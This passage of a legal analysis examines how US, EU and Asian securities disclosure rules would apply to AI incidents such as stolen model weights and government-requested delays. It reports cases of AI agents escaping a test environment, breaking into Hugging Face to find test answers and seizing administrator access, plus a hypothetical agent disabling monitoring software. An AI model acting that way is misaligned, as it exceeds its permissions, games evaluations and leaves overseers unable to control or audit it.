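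The Attorney General can also postpone only part of a report. The guidelines give the example of a company that could safely disclose when an incident happened but not its nature or scope. The developer might then have to file on Thursday that it had suffered a material incident earlier in the month, and leave out what the thief took. Its lawyers would have to draft the report carefully, because the law on half-truths still applies. A report that mentioned a minor disruption but omitted the theft could mislead investors more than no report.

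### AT&T's delay in 2024

On 19 April 2024 the US telecommunications company AT&T learned that someone claimed to have copied its call logs. It later found that attackers had taken files from its workspace on another company's cloud platform between 14 and 25 April. The files covered about six months of calls and texts in 2022 for nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers. They showed which numbers had been in contact and, for some records, which cell sites had handled the traffic, but they did not include names or the content of messages.

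AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after first hearing of it. AT&T said in its Form 8-K, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), a website that tracks such reports, that the Justice Department had determined on 9 May and again on 5 June that a delay was warranted. The first determination was in time only if AT&T decided on or after 3 May that the incident was material. AT&T did not give the length of either delay, but if the original deadline was 9 May and both delays ran for the full 30 days, the second ended on Monday 8 July, and 12 July was the last day on which AT&T could file.

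AT&T did not give the reasons for the delays either. It said it was working with law enforcement to arrest those responsible and understood that at least one person had been apprehended, which would fit the department's example of a planned arrest. *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident following Justice Dept. approval* (Friedman, 2024) reported that the department had granted the delay over national-security concerns. Both explanations could be true. In a letter to AT&T, US Senator Grassley wrote that the theft had put more than 90 million people's data at risk, potentially including records from federal agencies. A foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from a list of the numbers a government employee calls.

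AT&T reported the theft under Item 1.05, which is for material incidents, but said it had not materially affected the company's operations and was not reasonably likely to materially affect its finances. SEC staff later asked whether the incident was material at all. AT&T replied that an incident can be material without being likely to have a material impact on the company. That position is defensible under the "total mix" test, and it suggests that a developer could seek a delay for a theft that seemed important to investors before the developer could identify any financial loss.

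### F5's delay in 2025

The F5 breach is closer to the case of the stolen model, because the attackers took the company's own technology. F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that many large companies and government agencies use to manage and protect traffic to applications. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025) states that the company learned on 9 August 2025 that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had broken into its systems. The attackers had kept access for a long time and had taken part of the BIG-IP source code, along with information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on.

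The Justice Department determined on 12 September that a delay was warranted, and F5 filed on 15 October, 67 days after it discovered the attackers. A single 30-day delay is enough to explain the filing date. If the department's notice reached the SEC in time, F5 cannot have decided that the incident was material before 8 September, a month after the discovery, so nearly half of the 67 days passed before the company made that decision. Taking that long may have been reasonable in a complicated investigation.

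F5 filed on 15 October 2025, the same day that the government issued public instructions in CISA's emergency directive *ED 26-01* (2025). In the directive, which binds federal agencies, CISA warned that the attackers had stolen source code and vulnerability information, according to *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), a notice from FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services. Agencies had to list their BIG-IP devices, disconnect unsupported ones and install security patches by 22 October for the core products and by 31 October for the others, as Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident BIG-IP Source Code Theft Spurs Urgent Actions* set out. Daily Security Review's *F5 Releases Urgent BIG-IP Patches After Stolen Vulnerability Breach* reported that F5 released urgent patches. F5 also posted information for customers on its support site on the day of the filing.

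F5 did not say whether or why it had asked for more time, and an agency can also start the process. The most likely reason for the delay is that other attackers would have learned from an earlier filing that BIG-IP had unpatched flaws worth looking for, when customers could do little about them. By 15 October, customers could act on the news within the same week. But the delay also meant that for more than two months customers did not know that a foreign state might have details of the weaknesses in their equipment, so those who could have disconnected it or watched it more closely had no reason to. F5 said that it knew of no attacks using the undisclosed flaws.

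Cybersecurity agencies in the United States and the United Kingdom issued alerts after the disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). It is unclear whether the British had advance warning or simply worked fast. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) reported that by the next day people familiar with the matter were blaming Chinese state-backed hackers, although F5's filing had not named a country.

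F5's shares fell by 13.9% over the next two trading days, according to *F5, Inc. (FFIV) Investigation*, a page by Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors. Block found an average fall of about 3% after Item 1.05 filings, which is far smaller. The delay had given more investors time to buy at the old price. The shares later fell by another 7.8% in a day, when the effects on F5's business became clearer.

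Investors have sued F5 in *Smith v. F5*, which covers people who bought its shares between 28 October 2024 and 27 October 2025, according to Hagens Berman's *F5, Inc. (FFIV) Faces Securities Class Action Amid Cybersecurity Incident* (2025). Hagens Berman's own investigation focused on when F5 determined that the incident was material and whether it then met the four-business-day deadline. The Attorney General's finding does not settle these questions, because it excuses silence only after the deadline would have arrived.

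These two cases show that the department will grant delays of a month or more, and that companies can keep a secret for that long. They don't show how often it refuses, because a company whose request fails files on the ordinary date, and readers of the report would not normally know that it had asked.

A developer whose model was stolen would also benefit less from a delay than F5 did. F5 could use the time to write patches, which made the stolen information less valuable. Nobody can patch a copy of a model on someone else's server. The developer could fix the weakness that let the thief in, and the government could try to recover the files, but if the recovery failed, the danger would be about as great after 30 days as it was at the start.

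### Telecoms data, classified information and accounting records

Three other exceptions are less well known. The first, in paragraph (d) of Item 1.05, is for telecommunications companies. A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule required them to notify the Secret Service and the FBI when someone stole customers' calling records, and then to wait seven business days before saying anything in public. Paragraph (d) lets a company delay its Item 1.05 report for the same period if it informs the SEC, without involving the Attorney General. AT&T's stolen call logs were the kind of data the FCC rule protects, but a delay of seven business days would have been of little use to AT&T, which did not disclose the theft until July. The FCC had already proposed dropping the waiting period when the SEC adopted its rule.

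The exception for classified information is much older, dating from 1968. Exchange Act Rule 0-6 forbids companies to include in anything they file with the SEC or a stock exchange information that a US agency has classified under an executive order to protect national defence or foreign policy. The rule overrides any requirement to the contrary, so it applies to annual and quarterly reports as well as Item 1.05 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*). A matching rule covers the registration statements and prospectuses that companies use to sell securities (eCFR, *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*).

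Rule 0-6 lets a company leave classified information out of a filing, but the company must still file. It must first show the material to the responsible agency and obtain a written statement that the information is classified or that the agency is still deciding whether it is. The company files this statement in place of the omitted information and is entitled to rely on it. There is no 30-day limit, so the company can omit the information for as long as it remains classified.

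An AI developer cannot classify anything itself, and its weights do not become classified because they are valuable or dangerous. An agency would have to classify some fact about the theft, such as how American intelligence had identified the thief, and the developer would still have to report the rest. If the theft itself were classified, the developer might have very little left to report, but saying so in a public filing would attract journalists' attention. Rule 0-6 would work better alongside a delay than instead of one, because it could keep an intelligence source out of the report that the developer eventually files.

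The national-security exemption in Section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act covers only accounting requirements. A person who cooperates with the head of a federal department on national-security matters bears "no duty or liability under paragraph (2)" of the same subsection. Paragraph (2), which appears alongside the exemption in the Federal Reserve's *Section 13—Periodical and Other Reports*, requires companies to keep accurate books and records, maintain internal accounting controls, and pay a fee that supports the setting of accounting standards. The exemption does not remove the duty to file annual, quarterly or current reports, which comes from a different subsection, and it gives no protection from Rule 10b-5.

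The exemption also requires the head of the department to issue a specific written directive, under authority from the President, setting out the facts that justify it. The directive expires after a year unless the department renews it in writing, and each October the department must send the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress a summary of the directives in force. A draft in the SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977) would have limited the exemption to cases in which keeping proper accounts was likely to disclose classified information, but Congress did not keep that condition.

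Suppose the government asked the developer to rent servers under a false name as part of an operation to find the thief. A directive under section 13(b)(3) could protect the company if it recorded the payments under a misleading label, but the directive would not let the company keep quiet about the theft.

### What a delay does not cover

The Attorney General's finding postpones only "the disclosure required by this Item 1.05". The SEC noted in a footnote that companies remain subject to Regulation FD and to the laws against fraud and insider trading. A developer with a delay therefore still cannot tip off a favoured shareholder, and it must take care with its other publications. A quarterly report will often fall due during a 60-day delay and almost certainly during a 120-day one. Item 1.05(c) would be no defence if that report still described theft as a hypothetical risk, as the SEC said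 Unisys had done. The SEC could use its general power to exempt the company from other reporting rules, but only by a separate order.

A long delay also weakens the SEC's case against explicitly banning insiders from trading while a company assesses an incident. Some commenters wanted such a ban, but the SEC thought existing law was enough, partly because so little time would pass between a material incident and its disclosure. At F5 the gap was 67 days, and the people who knew by the end must have included company staff, outside investigators and officials at several agencies. Any of them could have made money by selling the shares short.

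The delay is also available only for cybersecurity incidents. If a developer's model does something dangerous without any "unauthorized occurrence" on the developer's information systems, Item 1.05 does not apply. The developer may then have no duty to publish. If it does have one for another reason, such as the need to correct an earlier statement, the Attorney General cannot suspend that duty under this rule.

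Commenters objected to letting the Attorney General alone decide. Some wanted other federal agencies, or state and local police, to be able to trigger a delay. The SEC replied that any agency could ask the Attorney General for one, and that the system needed a single point of contact to work. This is reasonable for an ordinary cyberattack, which the FBI would probably investigate anyway. In an AI emergency, the officials who best understood the danger might work at a technical institute or a health agency, and they would have only days to persuade the FBI and then the Justice Department that a public filing would do harm.

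Foreign governments cannot request a delay directly, because the Justice Department's guidelines provide for requests only from companies and US agencies. The Canadian Bankers Association told the SEC that the exemption was "indefensibly narrow, particularly for registrants with operations outside of the United States", and wanted any competent national, state or local law-enforcement authority to be able to request a delay. The SEC did not adopt this. If the stolen weights turned up on a server in Rotterdam and the Dutch police needed a week to seize it, they would have to ask the FBI or the developer to request a delay for them. An international body would have to do the same. The Attorney General could agree, since a failed raid in Rotterdam might well endanger Americans too, but the rule does not say whether a risk to public safety in another country is enough on its own. If no answer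 came by Thursday, the developer would have to disclose the theft, which could alert the thief before the police seized the server.

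## What do European and Asian market rules allow?

If the developer's shares also traded in Amsterdam, a second disclosure law would apply to the theft. Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". The article sets no deadline in days and, unlike Form 8-K, doesn't list specific events. A theft of weights, a model that damages customers' systems and the loss of a large contract all count as inside information if the news is precise and would probably move the share price.

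The duty under Article 17 applies to companies that requested or approved the trading of their shares or bonds on an EU market (European Union, 2024). A US company whose shares trade in Frankfurt without its involvement does not have this duty. The French developer Mistral is private, but ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, became its largest shareholder in 2025 and is listed in Amsterdam and New York.

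EU law also differs from US law on uncertain events. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that news of a possible event is precise enough to be inside information only if the event has a realistic prospect of happening, however large its effect would be. Under the US test in *Basic*, a 2% chance of losing $100 billion would count, but in the EU a 2% chance of theft might not be inside information. The developer could not rely on this for long, because the large transfer out of its server has already happened, and news of the transfer alone might move the share price.

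### When a company may delay

Article 17 lets a company postpone publication without asking permission if it meets three conditions. Banks and other financial institutions have an additional option, which requires a regulator's consent.

| | Any listed company, Article 17(4) | Financial institutions, Article 17(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | The company, with the markets regulator's consent |
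| Reason for the delay | Immediate disclosure would probably harm the company's legitimate interests | Disclosure could undermine the stability of the company and of the financial system, and delay is in the public interest |
| Earlier statements | The news must not be in contrast with the company's latest public statement on the same matter | No separate condition |
| Secrecy | The company can keep the information confidential | The company can keep the information confidential |
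| Time limit | None while the conditions hold | No fixed limit, but the regulator reviews the delay at least weekly |
| Explanation to the regulator | After publication, or only on request in some countries | Before the delay |

If the information stops being confidential, both kinds of delay end and the company must publish it as soon as possible. A rumour triggers this duty if it is accurate enough to show that confidentiality has been lost.

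The condition on earlier statements is new. Until 5 June 2026, a company had to show that its silence was unlikely to mislead the public. The Listing Act, a 2024 law meant to make European stock markets more attractive to companies, replaced this with the "in contrast" test. *Listing Act* (2026), a summary by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, lists interviews, social media posts and advertising among the statements that count. If the developer had stated on its website last month that nobody had ever taken its weights, it could not delay news of the theft. In the United States, the same statement might lead to a lawsuit, but it wouldn't cancel a national-security delay.

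The Listing Act also relaxed the duty for events that unfold in stages. A company no longer has to announce each step of a merger negotiation, only the final agreement. This does little for the victim of a theft, because under the Act's preamble (Council of the EU, 2024) a company should disclose a one-off event, unlike a staged process, as soon as it becomes aware of it, particularly when the event is outside its control. The developer therefore has no equivalent of the four business days that US rules allow after a company determines that an incident is material.

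The Regulation does not define "legitimate interests". The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, publishes a list of examples, and in February 2026 it proposed two additions that would matter in an AI emergency. Ganado Advocates' *ESMA consults on revised MAR Guidelines ahead of Listing Act disclosure reforms* describes the first as an order from a public authority to keep information confidential, for instance on grounds of public security, and the second as a major incident or cyberattack about which complete information is not yet available.

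ESMA expected to publish its final list of example grounds for delaying disclosure in the last quarter of 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU MAR developments May 2026* (2026). ESMA's own advisory group, the SMSG (2026), wants companies to read the examples as illustrations, not a closed list. If they do, a company could argue for a delay on other grounds, such as giving several governments time to agree on a response. It would still have to show that the delay served its own interests, because only financial institutions can justify a delay by the public interest.

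American and European rules differ in who decides whether a company may delay disclosure. Under Item 1.05, which covers a narrow class of events, a company that wants to postpone its report needs a written finding from the Attorney General within days. Article 17 covers far more events and lets the company decide for itself. A European delay is therefore quicker to obtain, and it is also available when a developer's own model does something dangerous without any intrusion. But the company bears the risk that a regulator will later disagree, and no official can extend the delay after a leak.

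Sharing inside information privately with a government does not trigger publication under Article 17. A company that shares such information in the normal course of its duties need not publish it if the recipient has a legal or contractual duty of confidentiality. This exception should cover the police and the authorities that receive confidential incident reports under the EU AI Act. The company must keep a list of its staff and advisers who have the information, with the date and time each received it.

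### Northern Rock and the secret rescue

In 2007 the governor of the Bank of England blamed European disclosure rules for preventing a quiet rescue of Northern Rock. The bank was the UK's fifth largest mortgage lender and depended on borrowing from other banks and selling its mortgages to investors, according to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). In August 2007, bad debts in the US mortgage market made banks and investors cautious, and Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for emergency support.

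At 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for and received the support. The parties finished the terms overnight and announced them at 7 am on Friday, according to the House of Commons *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. Long queues formed outside branches that day and the bank's website crashed. This was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, and it lasted until Monday, when the government promised to guarantee the deposits. By the following January, Northern Rock owed £26 billion in state loans, and in February the government nationalised it.

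The governor, Mervyn King, gave evidence to the committee on 20 September. He said he would have wanted "to have acted covertly as lender of last resort" and to publish the details afterwards, according to The Independent's *Bank chief defends money market cash injection*. A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to a bank when nobody else will. King said that the Market Abuse Directive, the forerunner of today's Regulation, had made this impossible. *Our hands were tied by the rules, says Governor* (Grice, 2007) reported that he had received "strong legal advice" to that effect. Northern Rock was a listed company, so it would have had to disclose the support as inside information. A post on the legal blog Head of Legal supported King's view.

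Mallinder (2008) reported that the European Commission denied it at once, pointing to an exemption for companies in serious danger. The CFA Institute's *FSA Consultation Paper 08/13* (2008), a submission from an association of investment professionals, quotes the text. A company could delay disclosure for a limited period if its financial viability was "in grave and imminent danger" and publicity would undermine "the conclusion of specific negotiations". Each side could find support in this wording. Northern Rock was plainly in danger, but its negotiations with the Bank of England ended early on Friday morning, and the exemption may well have ended then too.

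According to RTÉ's *Northern Rock made worse by UK*, Charlie McCreevy, the EU commissioner responsible for financial markets, blamed Britain for adding its own "gold-plated" requirements to the Directive. *Market abuse, Northern Rock and bank rescues* (Haynes, 2009) notes that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's markets regulator, questioned whether the British rules were stricter. Haynes's own explanation is that the drafters of market abuse law had not considered bank rescues. Two members of the European Parliament wanted King to withdraw the accusation, but a Bank of England official told a parliamentary hearing in January 2008 that King stood by it.

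Warner (2007), in *Jeremy Warner's Outlook*, instead blamed whoever had tipped off the BBC and called the Directive "a complete red herring". The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, also told the committee that the leak had removed the option of covert support. But he added that Northern Rock's board had believed it would have to make an announcement, according to press reports collected in the Equitable Members Action Group's *TreasCom 09 October 2007* (2007). Without the leak, depositors would probably have heard the same news a little later from the bank.

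The committee accepted that the Directive was a substantial legal barrier, but doubted that a large loan could have stayed secret. Straw's *Michael Fallon approved of Bank "covert support"* quotes its view that the market would soon have worked out who was borrowing. The committee criticised the authorities for taking days, rather than hours, to finalise and announce the support, and for failing to prepare the guarantee that eventually stopped the run.

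King's account therefore explains why the authorities expected to make the rescue public, but the disclosure rules did not cause the panic on their own. The news still did harm that the original problem might not have done. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told the committee that Northern Rock had not used the Bank of England's facility before the run and would not have needed it without one. The bank had arranged the loan as insurance, and publicity about it brought on the emergency. A developer might face something similar if it disclosed a precaution, such as asking a government for help containing a model, and customers took it as proof of disaster.

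### How the law changed for banks

In July 2008 the FSA proposed to state explicitly that a bank could have a legitimate interest in delaying disclosure of central bank support. The FSA's *Financial Services Authority To Consult On Changes To The Disclosure And Transparency* (2008) stressed that any such delay would be conditional and limited in time.

The CFA Institute objected that a silence of four or five months would mislead depositors and investors. It argued that large lenders would already have guessed the truth and withdrawn their money, so secrecy would mainly hurt small savers and shareholders. It also argued that investors who saw the bank struggling but did not know about the support might bet on its collapse. A few days after King's evidence, Varma had argued even more firmly in *Bank of England U-Turn* that disclosure requirements were "sacrosanct" and that central banks would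 have to live with them. The FSA adopted the change despite these objections.

That autumn the Bank of England secretly lent to two much larger banks, RBS and HBOS. The public learned more than a year later that the loans had reached £61.6 billion. This is strong evidence against the committee's prediction that the market would quickly notice a large covert operation, although one bank's borrowing was easier to hide when the whole banking system was in trouble. A later committee report, summarised in UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on bank guarantee MPs say* (2010), criticised the Treasury for not telling two parliamentary committees about its guarantee to the Bank of England for these loans.

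In the EU, Article 17(5) of the Regulation, adopted in 2014, explicitly lets a bank delay disclosing that it needs temporary help from a central bank, if the markets regulator consents. The regulator first consults the central bank or another supervisor, and if it refuses, the bank must publish immediately. This rule would have given Northern Rock a lawful way to keep quiet after signing the loan, but it would not have helped once the BBC had the story. An AI developer could use the rule only if it belonged to a group that qualified as a financial institution.

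### The United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Japan

London has no listed AI developer on the scale of those in New York or Hong Kong, though some investors there hold stakes in AI developers. Scottish Mortgage Investment Trust, which is listed in London, has invested in ByteDance, the Chinese developer of the Doubao models. The UK kept its own copy of the Market Abuse Regulation after leaving the EU, and the Listing Act did not change it. A company that delays disclosure under the UK rules must therefore still ensure that the delay is unlikely to mislead the public. HSF Kramer's *Amendments to EU MAR* advises companies listed in both the UK and the EU to assess each set of rules separately. The UK regulator still expects companies to follow the ESMA guidance that applied when the UK left, where it is still relevant. ESMA's proposed example of a public authority's order would not automatically apply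 in the UK.

Hong Kong matters more for AI because Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are listed there, as are the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which joined them in January 2026. Part XIVA of the Securities and Futures Ordinance requires a company to disclose inside information as soon as reasonably practicable, unless a Hong Kong statute or court order forbids it. The company may also withhold confidential information about an unfinished negotiation, a trade secret or central bank support. If a foreign law, court or government authority forbids disclosure, the company can ask the local regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, for a waiver. A ban imposed by Beijing would count as foreign because the Ordinance treats mainland China as a place outside Hong Kong, but an informal request from a ministry would not be grounds for a waiver.

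Japan's most relevant company is SoftBank Group, a Tokyo-listed company that is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's listing rules require companies to disclose specified decisions and events immediately, including damage suffered in the course of business, along with any other important fact that would significantly affect investors' decisions. The rules exempt minor events but do not state an exemption for cases where a government wants secrecy. If rumours spread, the exchange can question the company and require it to make a disclosure. A theft at OpenAI would not be SoftBank's own loss in the ordinary sense, so SoftBank would have to judge whether the theft was significant enough to disclose as an "other important fact".

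### A US delay with a second listing

A US delay does little for a company such as Alibaba or ASML, because foreign private issuers don't file Item 1.05 reports. The conflict arises for a US company with a second listing abroad. Suppose the developer's shares trade in Amsterdam at its own request. Investigators have traced the weights to the server in Rotterdam, and on Wednesday, the day before the developer's SEC deadline, the Attorney General grants a 30-day delay.

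The European duty probably began a week earlier, on the first Wednesday, when the logs showed that most of the files had left the company. The developer must have published the news as soon as possible or met the conditions for delay from then on. It has a reasonable case that publicity would harm its legitimate interest in recovering its property. The Attorney General's finding supports that case but is not an order to keep quiet, so it would not fit ESMA's proposed example. An order from a Dutch authority would fit better. (In Hong Kong, the finding would not justify a waiver either, for the same reason.)

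On the third Monday after the discovery, a Dutch newspaper reports that police are looking for a stolen AI model and names the developer. The information is no longer confidential, so Article 17 requires the developer to publish as soon as possible. Its US delay has 19 days left, but the Attorney General cannot suspend European law, and American investors can read an announcement in Amsterdam. The Dutch police may have only hours to reach the server before the thief sees the announcement.

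## Which AI incidents must a listed developer disclose?

Item 1.05 requires a company to disclose an event if it is a "cybersecurity incident" and the company decides that it is material. An event that fails either test may still require disclosure for another reason, for example because it has made an earlier statement misleading. A company that has no duty to disclose an event doesn't need permission to delay disclosure. The table gives the likely answers for six kinds of AI incident. The answers about AI agents are predictions, not settled law.

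| Incident | Is it a cybersecurity incident? | Is it likely to be material? | What else could require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Yes | Probably, if the business depends on the model | Earlier statements about security |
| Intrusion into business systems | Yes, unless the company authorised it | Usually not | State breach laws, if the intruder reached personal data |
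| Developer's own agent breaks into another company | Only if it also endangers the developer's systems or data | Depends on lawsuits, lost trade and new regulation | Rules on reporting material lawsuits |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | No | Only if it changes sales, costs or release plans | Quarterly reports, earlier safety claims |
| Misuse by a customer | Usually not | Rarely, for a single case | Earlier safety claims |
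| Agent weakens its developer's monitoring | Probably, if it had no permission | Rarely on its own | State AI incident laws, in narrow cases |

### Stolen weights and ordinary intrusions

The SEC's definition clearly covers the theft of a model's weights, but it is harder to apply when outsiders use a model without copying its weights. In April 2026, a group gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. A listed developer could not rule out disclosure on that basis, because the definition also covers outside systems that a company uses. However, the incident would be much less likely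 to be material than a theft of weights, because a developer can cut off an unwanted user but cannot stop someone who has the weights from using the model.

Competitors can also copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of extracting Claude's capabilities through large networks of accounts, in breach of its terms, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). A developer might lose as much business this way as it would if its model's weights were stolen. It is less clear that the copying endangers the confidentiality of information on the developer's systems, since each account receives only the answers the service was built to give.

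The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 is a more conventional case. Cathedral, a security start-up, announced on 26 October that its AI agents had found ways into them within 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that the agents exploited sales, personnel and IT software from other companies. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said the agents never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. But they reached some customers' business contact details and basic account records, and Anthropic informed federal officials, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post report.

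Anthropic was not yet listed at the time of Cathedral's announcement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for its first public share offering, bears the same date. If Item 1.05 had applied, the hardest question would have been whether the intrusion was "unauthorized", because Anthropic has a programme inviting outside researchers to look for flaws. If Cathedral kept to the programme's rules, Anthropic had arguably authorised the intrusion. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not fully followed the rules or disclosed everything it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. A listed company in this position might want to accuse the researchers of breaking the rules, but the accusation would strengthen the case that the company had suffered a cybersecurity incident.

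The data alone would probably not make the incident material. Salaries and contact lists seldom matter much to investors in a company of Anthropic's size. Investors might care more about what the messages revealed about unreleased models, or what the speed of the entry implied about the security of the weights. However, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off access the same day. A listed company might reasonably have reported the incident under Item 8.01 or not at all.

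A developer could still have to disclose an incident under other laws. All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, as Merken and Scarcella note, and these laws apply whether or not the breach is material to investors.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose model had powered the agent. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to by any human, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

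Neither company was listed. If Hugging Face had been, its breach would fairly clearly have met the definition, which does not distinguish between a human intruder and a program. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data, but had found no tampering with the public models on its site. Whether the incident was material is less clear, but a hosting service depends on its users' trust, so a cautious board might have found it material before the checks were complete.

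If the board had judged the intrusion material on Monday 13 July, at the start of the week in which the company detected it, the Item 1.05 report would have been due on Friday 17 July, a day after Hugging Face actually disclosed the intrusion. The report would have had to cover any material effect on the company's finances, which the real statement did not discuss. But the real statement explained how the intruder got in and advised users to replace their access tokens, neither of which Item 1.05 requires. Users whose accounts were at risk might have badly needed that advice, though investors could manage without it.

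OpenAI's case is harder because the most obvious victim was another company, Hugging Face. The definition requires danger to "a registrant's information systems" or the information on them, and Item 1.05 applies when the company "experiences" an incident. The natural reading is that the systems must be those of the company filing the report. If the agents had endangered only Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under this item, however serious the damage.

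The agents also harmed OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, states that they compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The SEC counts accidents as unauthorised occurrences, and OpenAI had put controls in place to prevent what the agents did. OpenAI would therefore have had a weak argument that nothing "unauthorized" had occurred on the grounds that it had started the agents itself and set them a hacking task.

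Once an incident meets the definition, the company must consider all its material effects on the business, including lawsuits over damage to others. The assessment can therefore include much larger harm elsewhere, even if the compromise of the developer's own systems was small.

OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products, but it delayed training runs for its most advanced models and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. A long delay could be material for a company whose value depends on its next model, though a delay of a few days probably would not be. OpenAI's first statement called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", which would make it harder to persuade a court that investors had no reason to care.

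OpenAI received a security alert on Sunday 19 July and linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on Monday. If it had decided that day that the incident was material, its report would have been due on Friday 24 July, three days after its public statement. On these assumptions, Item 1.05 would not have required either company to publish sooner.

A listed developer might have had more trouble showing that it had reached its decision "without unreasonable delay after discovery". A team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' activity in late May. The company opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage, but the leaders who responded did not yet understand what the agents were doing. Because the SEC treats related occurrences as a single incident, an investor's lawyer could argue that the company discovered it on 5 July, or even in May. The company would reply that it had discovered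 only parts of the incident. The outcome might depend on whether it should have connected those parts through its internal reporting.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The tests involved an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Because Anthropic used that environment, it might have had to treat it as one of its own information systems if it had been a listed company. But if the models endangered only the three victims' systems, Anthropic would have had no cybersecurity incident to report.

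The definition can therefore treat two incidents differently even if they do the same harm to outsiders. A developer may have to file a report if its agent damages the developer's own research cluster while leaving it, but may not have to if the agent leaves without damaging the cluster.

The three victims did suffer cybersecurity incidents, but a company cannot assess an intrusion it does not know about. Two of them told Anthropic that they had not detected the activity, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that the party that caused the incident held the main evidence, and that at least some victims learned of it only months after the earliest activity. A listed victim must start assessing materiality once the developer privately calls to inform it. It may then have to disclose the incident publicly, even if the developer and the government would both prefer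 to keep it quiet.

### Dangers without a break-in

A developer's tests might show that its next model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Item 1.05 would not apply, because nobody has entered a system without permission. According to Merken and Scarcella, another duty might arise if the results involved a data breach, an effect on investors, consumer harm or an industry-specific rule. If the developer had to cancel a release on which its sales forecasts depended, investors would want to know. If it could add a filter and release the model on time, the discovery might make little difference to them.

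A dangerous capability can be good news for shareholders. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said Mythos could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" and offered a preview to companies including Apple, Amazon and Cisco. An ability that would help an attacker was also useful to large customers who wanted to find their own flaws first. Good news can also be material, but a developer can usually choose when to announce it.

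The developer's earlier statements about safety may matter more. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had published a risk report raising its rating of the risk that models tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation they work for from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to the recent incidents. A listed developer cannot safely repeat such a rating to investors after its own tests have contradicted it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could also act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The rules against misleading statements put less pressure on secretive developers that publish no risk reports, because they have fewer statements to keep accurate.

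Misuse by customers usually falls outside Item 1.05 as well. Chowdhary recalls that in November 2025 Anthropic accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of using Claude Code, its coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations. Such attacks run partly on the developer's computers, but the systems at risk belong to the victims. Item 1.05 could apply if the hackers took over other customers' accounts, because those accounts and the data in them are on the developer's systems.

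One customer's crime will rarely be material to a company with millions of users, although a series of such crimes might drive away business or bring new regulation. Strauss and colleagues say investors should hear about AI incidents such as systematic model failures, major service outages, and errors that require a remedy for many customers. These are all product failures, whereas a model that helps a criminal may be working as designed.

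In the reverse case, an agent weakens its developer's monitoring. This endangers the developer's own systems, but the immediate cost may be close to nothing. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to speed up a slow test, and the agent turns off the software that records what agents do. The engineer notices an hour later and turns it back on. Turning off the software endangered the integrity of an information system, so it meets the definition if the agent had no permission. The company might argue that the engineer's instruction and access rights amounted to permission, but that would be difficult if the company had expressly told the agent to leave the monitoring alone.

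Investors would have little reason to care about the lost hour of records, but a government might consider it one of the most important events of the year, because it would be evidence that the developer could not rely on its own controls. Without those records, the company may also never be able to establish whether the agent did something material during that hour. Some state laws require reports when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, although Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that these laws covered even the Hugging Face breach.

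### How a grave danger can be immaterial

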